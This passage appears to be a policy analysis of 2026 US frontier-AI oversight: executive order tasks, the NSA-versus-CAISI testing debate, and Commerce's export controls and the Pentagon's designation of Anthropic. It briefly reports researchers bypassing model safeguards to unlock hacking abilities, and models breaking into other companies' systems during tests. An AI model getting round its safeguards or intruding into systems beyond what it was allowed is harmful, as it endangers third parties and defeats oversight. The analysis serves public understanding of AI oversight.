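Congress creates similar overlaps in ordinary statutes. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), by Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, describes how often several agencies each have authority over part of a problem that none can solve alone. It sets out a range of rules for coordinating them. The weakest lets an agency consult another if it chooses, and a somewhat stronger one requires it to consult. Still stronger rules require the agency to respond publicly to the advice, or to follow it unless it can justify not doing so. The strongest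 requires the other agency's consent.

Most of the links between agencies in the June directives are relatively weak, because they require one agency to consult another but not to respond to the advice. Freeman and Rossi see presidential management as a way to get agencies to coordinate where statutes do not make them. But EO 14409 puts nobody in charge of that management, creates no council like Biden's, and sets no procedure for settling a disagreement between, say, Treasury and the NSA. Freeman and Rossi were also writing mainly about regulators that work in public, where ignoring another agency's advice can look bad in court. That pressure is much weaker when the benchmark is classified.

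### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The table follows the text that the White House published in the Federal Register.

| Task | Lead | Consulted or coordinating | Due (2026) | Did the lead already have the power and staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | None named | July 2 | Power, yes; staff come from member agencies |
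| Defend the Defense Department's networks | Defense | None named | July 2 | Yes |
| Defend civilian federal networks; expand AI-enabled defensive tools; help states and infrastructure operators get tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | OMB, national security adviser, cyber director | July 2 | Power over civilian agencies only; CISA had lost about a third of its staff |
| Form the clearinghouse | Treasury | Cyber director, NSA, CISA | July 2 | Relationships in finance; no power to compel and no specific budget request |
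| Look for grant money for AI flaw detection | OMB | Cyber director, CISA | July 2 | Yes, but no new money |
| Expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | None named | August 1 | Yes |
| Build the classified benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly | Chief of staff through the cyber director; science adviser; Commerce through NIST | August 1 | Mainly at the NSA |
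| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | NSA director | Cyber director, science adviser, CISA, others in Defense | August 1 for the threshold | Technical staff, yes; no power over developers |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly, with developers | Same as for the benchmark | August 1 | No power to compel |
| Prioritize prosecuting AI-assisted hacking | Attorney general | None named | None | Yes |

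The network clauses follow divisions that Congress had already set. Under the 2014 act, Homeland Security's directives do not apply to national security systems or the networks of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Trump therefore could not have used an order to put CISA, or anyone else, in charge of defending the whole government's networks. Two of the three clauses require so little that it would be hard to prove a failure to comply. Under them, the defense secretary and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that Defense chairs, must both "prioritize" cyber defense by taking "appropriate and expeditious action".

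CISA's clause is more demanding, and the agency's existing power is limited. Its three-day patching rule binds civilian agencies, but Inside Privacy reported that the acting director could only "strongly" encourage everyone else to do something similar. The clause also requires getting tools to hospitals, banks and utilities. That takes money and people, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear where the funding would come from.

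How the work of forming the clearinghouse is divided depends partly on how one reads the commas. The treasury secretary, "in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the Secretary of War", through the NSA, and the secretary of homeland security, through CISA, must form it. The most natural reading is that Treasury leads and consults the other three, but the sentence could also mean that Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security form the clearinghouse together and consult only the cyber director. The Congressional Research Service listed Treasury first, as the lead. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a client alert on the launch from the law firm K&L Gates, lists all three departments as implementing it, which is closer to the joint reading. Each of these agencies could cite the text to support its view of who was in charge.

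The order's section on frontier models makes Treasury, the NSA and CISA joint leads for both the benchmark and the framework, and names no chair. The Congressional Research Service describes the division differently. It lists the NSA first for the benchmark and leaves Treasury out of that task, then lists Treasury first for the framework.

The directive singles out the NSA once. The three leads develop a process for determining the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, and the NSA director then makes "such a determination". Read literally, that phrase could cover only setting the threshold. Just Security interprets it as also covering the decision about each model, which is probably what the drafters meant, because the directive gives that job to no one else. Either way, the director must consult the cyber director, the science adviser and CISA, but need not consult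 Treasury or Commerce. Treasury therefore helps design the test but has no guaranteed say in interpreting the results, and Commerce has an even smaller role despite CAISI's testing experience.

Once a model is covered, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials originally planned on 90 days, and Just Security cites press reports that the cut was critical to winning over skeptical companies. The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long those partners can have a model before everyone else does.

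The final version of the order added a clause on licensing, according to Defense One (2026). Under the clause, nothing in "this section" is to "be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, so agencies cannot use the frontier model section as their authority for a license. This is narrower than Defense One's description of the clause as forbidding agencies to impose licensing or preclearance requirements on AI products. If a department has authority from somewhere else, the clause does not take it away, and a separate provision preserves the powers the law already gives departments. Commerce could therefore impose export controls on Anthropic later the same month without violating the order.

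Critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". Just Security emphasizes that large developers stand to gain a partnership with the White House and some control over who gets new models early, advantages that smaller competitors may lack. Both explanations can be true, since a company can join partly for the advantages and partly to avoid the possible consequences of refusing.

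In a clause headed "Protection Against Criminal Actors", Trump told the attorney general to prioritize AI-assisted offenses under existing laws, including those on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud. The clause creates no new crimes, because a president cannot do so by executive order.

### What NSPM-11 adds

NSPM-11 covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security systems or roles. Much of it is about adopting AI quickly, with security as one of several conditions.

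| Office | Main tasks | Due (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | September 3 |
| Defense and the DNI, with other agencies that do intelligence work | Change procurement so that they can adopt the most advanced models quickly, from several vendors | October 3 |
| Defense, Energy, the DNI and the NSA, through the NSA's AI Security Center | Work with willing companies to protect models and data centers | October 3 |
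| Defense, the DNI and the NSA | Write baseline AI security practices and standard testing methods | October 3 |
| DNI | Give priority to intelligence on foreign AI | None |
| Energy | Develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, its AI-for-science program | None |
| OMB | Write a policy on AI in national security systems, with the Committee on National Security Systems; plan secure computing facilities, with the science adviser | September 3 |
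| Office of Personnel Management | Start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | October 3 |
| State | Write a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI | None |

The national security adviser leads none of these. He, the science adviser, the OMB director and the cyber director receive the baseline security strategy for review before publication. The testing methods go only to the science adviser and the cyber director. The national security adviser had a larger role under Biden, whose 2023 order put him and the deputy chief of staff for policy in charge of preparing a national security memorandum on AI.

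Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinds and replaces Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024. Biden's memorandum made CAISI, under its earlier name, the government's primary point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing. It also assigned classified testing of cyber risks to the NSA, and of nuclear and radiological risks to Energy. NSPM-11 does not mention Commerce. CAISI could continue testing under its agreements with companies, but it no longer had a presidential memorandum naming it as their primary point of contact.

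The memorandum requires Defense, the DNI and other agencies with national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off, degrade or block the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, but must report each one personally, in writing, to the science adviser and the national security adviser.

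### Overlaps and gaps

A large developer would deal with several groups of officials under the two directives. Treasury wants its help with the clearinghouse, and Treasury, the NSA and CISA together want early access to its models. The NSA's AI Security Center offers help against theft. CAISI has its own testing agreements, and the military and the intelligence agencies are potential customers. The White House anticipated some of this in NSPM-11, which directs agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable".

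Two of these relationships could conflict. A company that refuses the military some uses of its models, as Anthropic did, might be sharing those models with the NSA under the order while its contracts are at risk under the memorandum. The drafters seem to have seen this problem, since the waiver rules list testing arrangements and threat intelligence sharing among the possible exceptions.

The directives also overlap on testing. The classified benchmark under EO 14409 measures what models can do in cyberspace, while the testing methods under NSPM-11 are for checking whether systems are fit for national security work. The NSA is central to both, so it can reconcile them if its staff coordinate. The DNI has an equal share in the NSPM-11 testing methods but no role in the benchmark.

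The gaps are more serious:

- Neither directive gives anyone the job of deciding which foreign customers or governments may use an American frontier model. Export controls already existed, and the drafters left them alone. State does not appear in EO 14409 at all. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.
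- A model becomes "covered" because of its cyber capabilities alone. If a developer's tests showed that a new model was mediocre at hacking and very good at virology, the order would give no agency a reason to look at it.
- NSPM-11 carefully defines "AI incident response", including recovery from attacks on AI systems, and then never uses the term. The classified annex may assign the task. In the public text, nobody has it.

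The assignments were a poor guide to who would lead next. EO 14409 only asks others to consult Commerce, but Commerce had the most prominent role within weeks because it already had a legal power that the order did not change. The DNI leads or shares the lead on eight of the tasks in NSPM-11 and has no tasks in EO 14409, but was coordinating the whole field by October.

### Which deadlines the agencies met

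CISA issued its patching directive on June 10, just over three weeks early, but the directive covered only the first part of the agency's assignment.

The clearinghouse, which the administration named Gold Eagle, was due on July 2. The White House announced it on July 14, a small delay for a new body involving three departments and private companies. It may have been running for a while by then, as CyberScoop (2026) reported the White House's statement that it had already begun receiving intelligence on flaws and ranking patches. The White House (2026) also emphasized that Gold Eagle relies on "existing authorities and resources", as does nearly everything else in the order.

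It is harder to tell whether most of the other tasks were completed. EO 14409 does not require anyone to report that a task is done, and an instruction to "prioritize" something produces nothing to inspect. NSPM-11's deadlines passed on September 3 and October 3, but many of the results would be classified or internal documents, so it is uncertain how many deadlines the agencies met.

The voluntary framework was due on Saturday, August 1. On Monday, August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that companies would come in the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The official gave no details of its contents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on September 10, and Conner found the same on October 13. The order set a deadline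 for designing the framework but not for releasing it, so the agencies could finish the framework without telling the public which models it covered.

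## Who tests frontier models: Commerce or the National Security Agency

By the time the agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, Commerce had been testing frontier models for almost two years. Trump had nevertheless put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models the framework covers. The NSA has far more hacking expertise than Commerce, but it is an intelligence agency with less experience of testing commercial models before release. Both agencies stayed involved after June, and the argument over which should lead continued.

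### How Commerce became the main tester

Commerce created the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023, at President Biden's direction. Elizabeth Kelly was its first director. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, as its head of AI safety. Placing the institute in NIST was fairly unthreatening to companies, because NIST has no power to punish them for a bad result.

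In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. The institute still published some results with its British counterpart, reporting on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December.

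In October 2024, Biden gave the institute a more formal role through National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which divided testing by subject and by whether it was classified. The institute would lead unclassified tests before release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, had 120 days to develop a way to run quick classified tests of how much a model could help with offensive hacking. The Energy Department would handle nuclear and radiological risks, where even a good list of test questions might reveal something about weapon design.

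As the main contact for developers, the institute would normally tell a company if any agency found that its model could seriously endanger the public. A developer could therefore deal with one office while three agencies tested its model.

In November 2024 Commerce set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) group to connect these agencies, with members from Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The group continued after the change of president. The DeepLearning.AI article *US to evaluate upcoming models* describes TRAINS as the body that would evaluate models under the agreements Commerce announced in May 2026.

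Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" from its name. The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The job changed less than the name, as CAISI stayed inside NIST, and NIST (2025) still described it as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that its staff worked informally with OpenAI and Anthropic early in the new administration, testing models for hacking skill and for help with biological and nuclear weapons.

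CAISI seemed to be gaining influence in the spring of 2026. In early May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was considering a process in which developers would release models only after showing they were safe, "just like an FDA drug", as Goldman reported.

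Less than a month later, EO 14409 put Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the new testing process, and Commerce was one of the agencies they had to consult. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR compared the signed order with the draft that Trump had rejected in May and found that the drafters had added the commerce secretary to the consultation list only after that draft.

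| Task | NSM-25 (October 2024) | EO 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main contact for developers | AI Safety Institute | None named |
| Classified tests of hacking ability | NSA, coordinating with the institute | Treasury, NSA and CISA; Commerce consulted |
| Designating models for special treatment | No such category | NSA director |
| Unclassified tests before release | AI Safety Institute | Not mentioned |
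| Biological and chemical risks | AI Safety Institute, with other agencies helping to plan classified tests | Not mentioned |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy | Not mentioned |
| Telling developers about findings | AI Safety Institute | Treasury, NSA and CISA, "as appropriate" |

The administration has not publicly explained the demotion in detail. One likely reason is friction between the White House and Commerce. In April, Commerce hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI and dismissed him within days, after unnamed officials complained that nobody had told them about the appointment. Three days after the order, NSPM-11 also ended CAISI's status under NSM-25 as the main contact for developers.

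### What happens to a model under the order

The text of the order describes a process with five steps:

1. Treasury, the NSA and CISA maintain a classified benchmarking process that measures what a model can do in cyberspace. They also work out the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold. Nothing in the order obliges it to ask.
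3. The NSA director decides whether the model meets it.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to BGR.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

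The order does not explain how officials can carry out the second step before the fourth. To score a model, they need to run it or trust the developer's own results, but the order provides for access only to models that are already covered. Presumably the framework deals with this, either through an earlier round of testing or by letting developers submit scores.

Keeping the benchmark classified helps keep models from learning the answers in training, which would make their scores unreliable. The best questions might also draw on unpatched flaws or on techniques that US hackers still use, and publishing those would help attackers more than any model does.

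The order gives much less detail about what happens after a finding, providing only that officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asked in June what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the testers had finished, or if the two sides disagreed about how serious a weakness was. Since the process is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway, though it would know that the government had other ways to hurt it.

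Events that month gave developers a reason to take this seriously. On June 26, well before the framework existed, OpenAI announced that at the administration's request it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it could again offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, two weeks after Commerce's export controls had forced it offline. The government was therefore already helping to choose trusted partners, the last step of the process, before the agencies had built the first step.

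### What is still secret

The agencies finished the framework days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. According to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, the White House did not immediately explain what the government's own tests would measure or how it would report the results. It invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to the meeting on August 4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and the company's upcoming models. The largest developers therefore probably know a good deal about the framework.

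Congress seems to have known less. Lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" that same week (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner could not even find out who was allowed to read it.

Information released since August is more about who takes part than about the rules. In late August, the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's role in the program but did not name the companies involved (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In October, a news report said CAISI also had a role. No published document gives the threshold, the number of models tested or any test results.

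The White House could publish the order of the steps, the agency a developer should call, the deadline for an answer and any right to appeal without helping hackers, so the case for keeping the test questions secret does not apply to these details. Smaller developers would learn a lot from them because, as far as anyone has reported, they were not at the August meetings.

### The case for the NSA

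A hacking test is hard to interpret without knowing what attackers can already do. Suppose a model finds a way into a widely used router. If a foreign intelligence service has used the same method for years, the model adds little danger from that service, though it might help less capable criminals. If nobody has seen the method before, the result is more alarming. Few civilian testers could tell these cases apart, but the NSA is in a good position to do so because it spends much of its time watching foreign hackers.

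The agency also has the people and the classified facilities. Its AI Security Center, created in 2023, is part of a larger NSA unit that helps defense contractors and other companies protect their networks. According to press reports that Horizon cites, the center had been working with CAISI on evaluations. It was also advising a joint NSA and Cyber Command project on how to run leading commercial models on the most highly classified systems.

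The main supporters of this view are the NSA's leaders and the officials who wrote it into the order, which does not give their reasons. In August, the NSA's deputy director spoke of wanting access to "all" models. Kratsios made a similar suggestion in 2025, that other agencies could take over some of CAISI's tests.

People who prefer a civilian lead can answer that the NSA could contribute all this without being in charge. Under NSM-25, it ran the classified hacking tests while Commerce handled the companies. But a civilian lead might then have to relay a result it could not check. If CAISI's staff could not see the classified tests, they could tell a developer that its model had failed but could not explain how.

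### The case for a civilian agency

OpenAI is the best-known supporter of a civilian lead. Horizon reports that the company argued publicly that a civilian agency should handle evaluations, and pressed the government to keep CAISI's role and make it more central. By August, OpenAI was also asking policymakers to increase CAISI's funding.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in who tests its models, and a developer might well prefer CAISI because it has no compulsory powers. But OpenAI also asked for CAISI to be stronger and better funded, which a company hoping to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to do. A more charitable reading is that a developer with customers around the world does not want to tell them that a US spy agency inspects its products first.

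Trust matters more than usual because testing is voluntary. By May 2026 five large developers had testing agreements with CAISI. The NSA had a more difficult relationship with at least one of them, Anthropic, because of the company's dispute with the Defense Department. The department had tried to blacklist Anthropic by designating it a "supply chain risk", which a federal judge found unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center. If the NSA ran the tests, Anthropic would still have to hand its most sensitive models to part of that department. The NSA's supporters could reply that Anthropic cooperated with the government anyway, and that a company with a valuable model has little choice. That is probably true of the largest developers, but it makes it harder to call the testing voluntary.

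The second argument is that CAISI covers a broader range of risks. The NSA's expertise is mostly in hacking and intelligence, while CAISI's mandate includes biology, and TRAINS gave it access to experts on chemical and biological weapons. If the NSA became developers' point of contact, the national laboratories could test for those dangers, but someone would have to send the laboratories the models.

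The most serious argument concerns offensive operations. The NSA protects networks and also breaks into foreign ones, and its director commands the military's hackers. When the agency learns of a new flaw in common software, its defenders would like the vendor to patch it, while its spies might like to use it first. The government has an interagency process for deciding which flaws to keep secret, but that process was built for flaws found by people, and Mythos found flaws far faster than any human team.

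The order does not settle what NSA staff may do with flaws they discover while testing a company's unreleased model. It requires only "appropriate" protections, including some on "use". Whether those protections forbid the NSA to keep the flaws for its own operations depends on the unpublished framework. The agency's defenders could point out that the Treasury-led clearinghouse now offers a way to get such flaws patched, and that the AI Security Center is on the defensive side of the agency. Both points are fair, but outsiders cannot check them against what the agency does in practice.

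The same argument took place over computer security in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA's director a leading role in securing government computers, including some that held unclassified information. Companies, civil liberties groups and many members of Congress disliked having an intelligence agency set rules for civilian systems. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the agency that soon became NIST responsible for the standards for unclassified federal systems, with the NSA as its technical adviser.

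That law put a civilian agency in charge, but much of the expertise stayed with the NSA. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random-number generator the NSA had promoted. Encryption depends on numbers that nobody can guess. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in this generator might be able to predict its output. After documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness, NIST told people to stop using the generator and then removed it from the standard. This episode is the best historical evidence for keeping the NSA away from civilian standards, but it is also evidence that a civilian lead agency offers little protection if its staff cannot independently check what the NSA gives them.

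Openness should help with that problem, because outside researchers can find mistakes in a published method. The two researchers in 2007 worked from a public document, but nobody outside the government can check a classified benchmark that way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order because the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch an error.

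Its proposed remedy leaves the final decision with cleared officials and adds independent assessors. These would be federally funded research and development centers, nonprofit organizations that do long-term technical work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE. They have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners. The plan would deal reasonably well with technical mistakes but less well with pressure from the NSA's side, because the Defense Department would select the assessors and already pays for much of their work.

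The NSA therefore has the stronger claim to run the tests for hacking, but its advantages give it little claim to manage the whole relationship with developers or to judge other dangers. NSM-25 already separated those jobs, and the order's critics have mostly asked for a similar division.

### What the two agencies did after June

In the second half of the year, CAISI had more work than EO 14409 implied, but lacked the stability to support it. According to Johnson, the White House was treating CAISI's evaluations in July as one of the key ways to decide which models represented a real jump in hacking or other capabilities. The order assigns a similar judgment to the NSA's director. The White House may have relied on CAISI as a stopgap while the agencies built the classified benchmark.

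Then Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned on July 20 after three months in the job. Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks, Axios reported, and gave the job temporarily to Arvind Raman, NIST's new director. Raman was still filling in more than three months later. A week after Fall resigned, NIST launched a separate platform for grading AI models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), but it measures performance in selected areas and is no substitute for security testing.

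CAISI also stopped publishing its evaluations. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and CAISI had not resumed publishing by early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. This considerably weakens the argument from openness. A civilian agency can publish its work more easily than the NSA can, but only if its superiors allow it.

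In the fall the administration renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays this from The Information, which cited unnamed officials. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. Both accounts could be true, though each favors the official's own side.

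By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that political appointees would soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the center more attention and perhaps increase its $10 million in annual funding.

Much less is public about the NSA. Its deputy director's remarks in August confirm that it has a key role in the testing program, as intended under the order. The October 3 deadline for its AI Security Center to start working with companies under NSPM-11 has also passed. No public account gives a result from that work or names a model that the director has designated, so it is hard to tell from outside how much the agency has done.

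In practice, the NSA has the central place the order gave it, but testing has departed from the order in two ways. CAISI kept a role that goes beyond being consulted, and the White House began to manage CAISI directly, which the order does not provide for. Cairncross left in November, and Clayton, his acting successor, already oversaw the NSA as DNI. If CAISI's officials still report to the cyber director's office, Clayton now has a say over testers at both CAISI and the NSA.

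## How departments take the lead by using powers they already hold

Neither CAISI nor the NSA can stop a company from selling a model that does badly in their tests. Doing so requires statutory authority, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick already had under a 2018 law. EO 14409 gave Commerce little more than a right to be consulted, but ten days later, on June 12, 2026, Lutnick used the 2018 law against Anthropic's two newest models and became the official the company had to satisfy.

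A department head with a usable statute can take the lead in this way, regardless of who the latest directive puts in charge. He or she can act within days, while a new order takes weeks of drafting and clearance. A company that wants relief then has to ask that department head for it, and the rest of the government has to respond to an action already taken. This doesn't always work, though. In March the Pentagon had used different statutes against the same company and gained much less influence over AI policy.

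### The June 12 letter

Export controls require sellers to get a government license before they send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export", so a company may need a license to share it with its own foreign engineers.

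BIS normally sets controls by publishing rules, but it can also tell a single company by private letter that certain transactions need a license. Commerce has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters often come before a broader public rule.

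Anthropic launched the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. According to press reports summarized in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), researchers found a way to bypass the safeguards and give users the models' full hacking abilities, and an American company reported the problem to senior officials. The company was apparently Amazon, and its contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too.

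Bessent could take the complaint but had no good way to act on it, because Treasury runs financial sanctions and leads the reviews of foreign investment in American companies, and neither is an obvious tool for restricting an American company's own product. How the matter passed from Bessent to Lutnick is not public. The BIS undersecretary, Jeffrey Kessler, played down Amazon's part when he testified to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, and he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He added that CAISI, not BIS, does such assessments for Commerce.

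Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before any export, reexport or transfer of either model. The requirement covered foreign persons anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

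Because the power covered only foreign access, Americans could legally go on using both models. But Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Lutnick restored access in two stages. On June 26 he exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase the letter did not explain, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under control until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new BIS evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration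 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### Whether Commerce had the power it used

Lutnick cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a provision in Commerce's regulations that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

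Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises technology companies, doubts that these provisions cover everything the letter did. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A Biden-era rule from January 2025 covered model weights, but the Trump administration had announced that it would rescind that rule.

The bigger problem is that most customers never receive a copy of a model. They send questions over the internet to a computer that Anthropic controls or rents, and it sends back answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that such use of cloud software was not an export, and it has left those opinions on its website. Members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to let BIS regulate this use, which suggests they thought BIS could not already do so. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries,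 while Lutnick's letter covered Canadians and Britons as well. Even so, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies.

A court may never settle the question. Most decisions under the 2018 act are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge an agency, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued partly on that ground, but Lutnick's withdrawal removed most of what it was complaining about.

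### Lutnick's return

Unnamed people told Axios that Lutnick had been out of favor before June. They said he had gone off message in television interviews and did not fully understand what his department controlled. After the letter, a senior administration official told Axios, "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem." Within a week, Lutnick stood next to Trump at a G7 press conference. Bessent was there too, so Commerce's rise did not push Treasury out.

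Neither of the June directives gives BIS a task, so a reader would not have expected this from them. Horizon noted later that month that Commerce had become "more central again".

The power also changed what the directives meant for other companies. Kessler told the House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that ignored the process in EO 14409. The order authorizes no licensing requirement and only asks others to consult Commerce, but a Commerce official was now saying that companies that did not volunteer might face restrictions.

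Lutnick became less prominent over the summer and fall. The White House began to manage CAISI more directly, and in October Trump gave the coordinating role to Clayton. But Commerce kept its claim to control access to models, and it could send another letter to Anthropic or one of its rivals.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic started with a contract. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the department asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing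 law did not account for the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that the company endangers national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

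Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the undersecretary whose memo had justified the decision, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract language.

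Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military and intelligence systems. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives similar powers to the defense secretary and the heads of other agencies, and its definition of the risk covers acts by "any person."

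Neither statute let Hegseth ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. The wider ban came from Trump's post, and agencies obeyed it quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders. On March 2, Bessent announced that Treasury would stop using all of the company's products.

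This unity lasted only a few weeks. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the ban and the designation under the 2010 statute, and on April 7 Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. By mid-April, according to news reports cited in Lin's later ruling, the Office of Management and Budget was working out how agencies could use Mythos, and NASA and the Defense Department's own NSA were starting to deploy it. Lin's order probably made this easier, but the agencies acted mainly because they wanted the model. In May government lawyers were still defending the designation in court while other officials tried to work out how to adopt Mythos (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

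### Two courts, two answers

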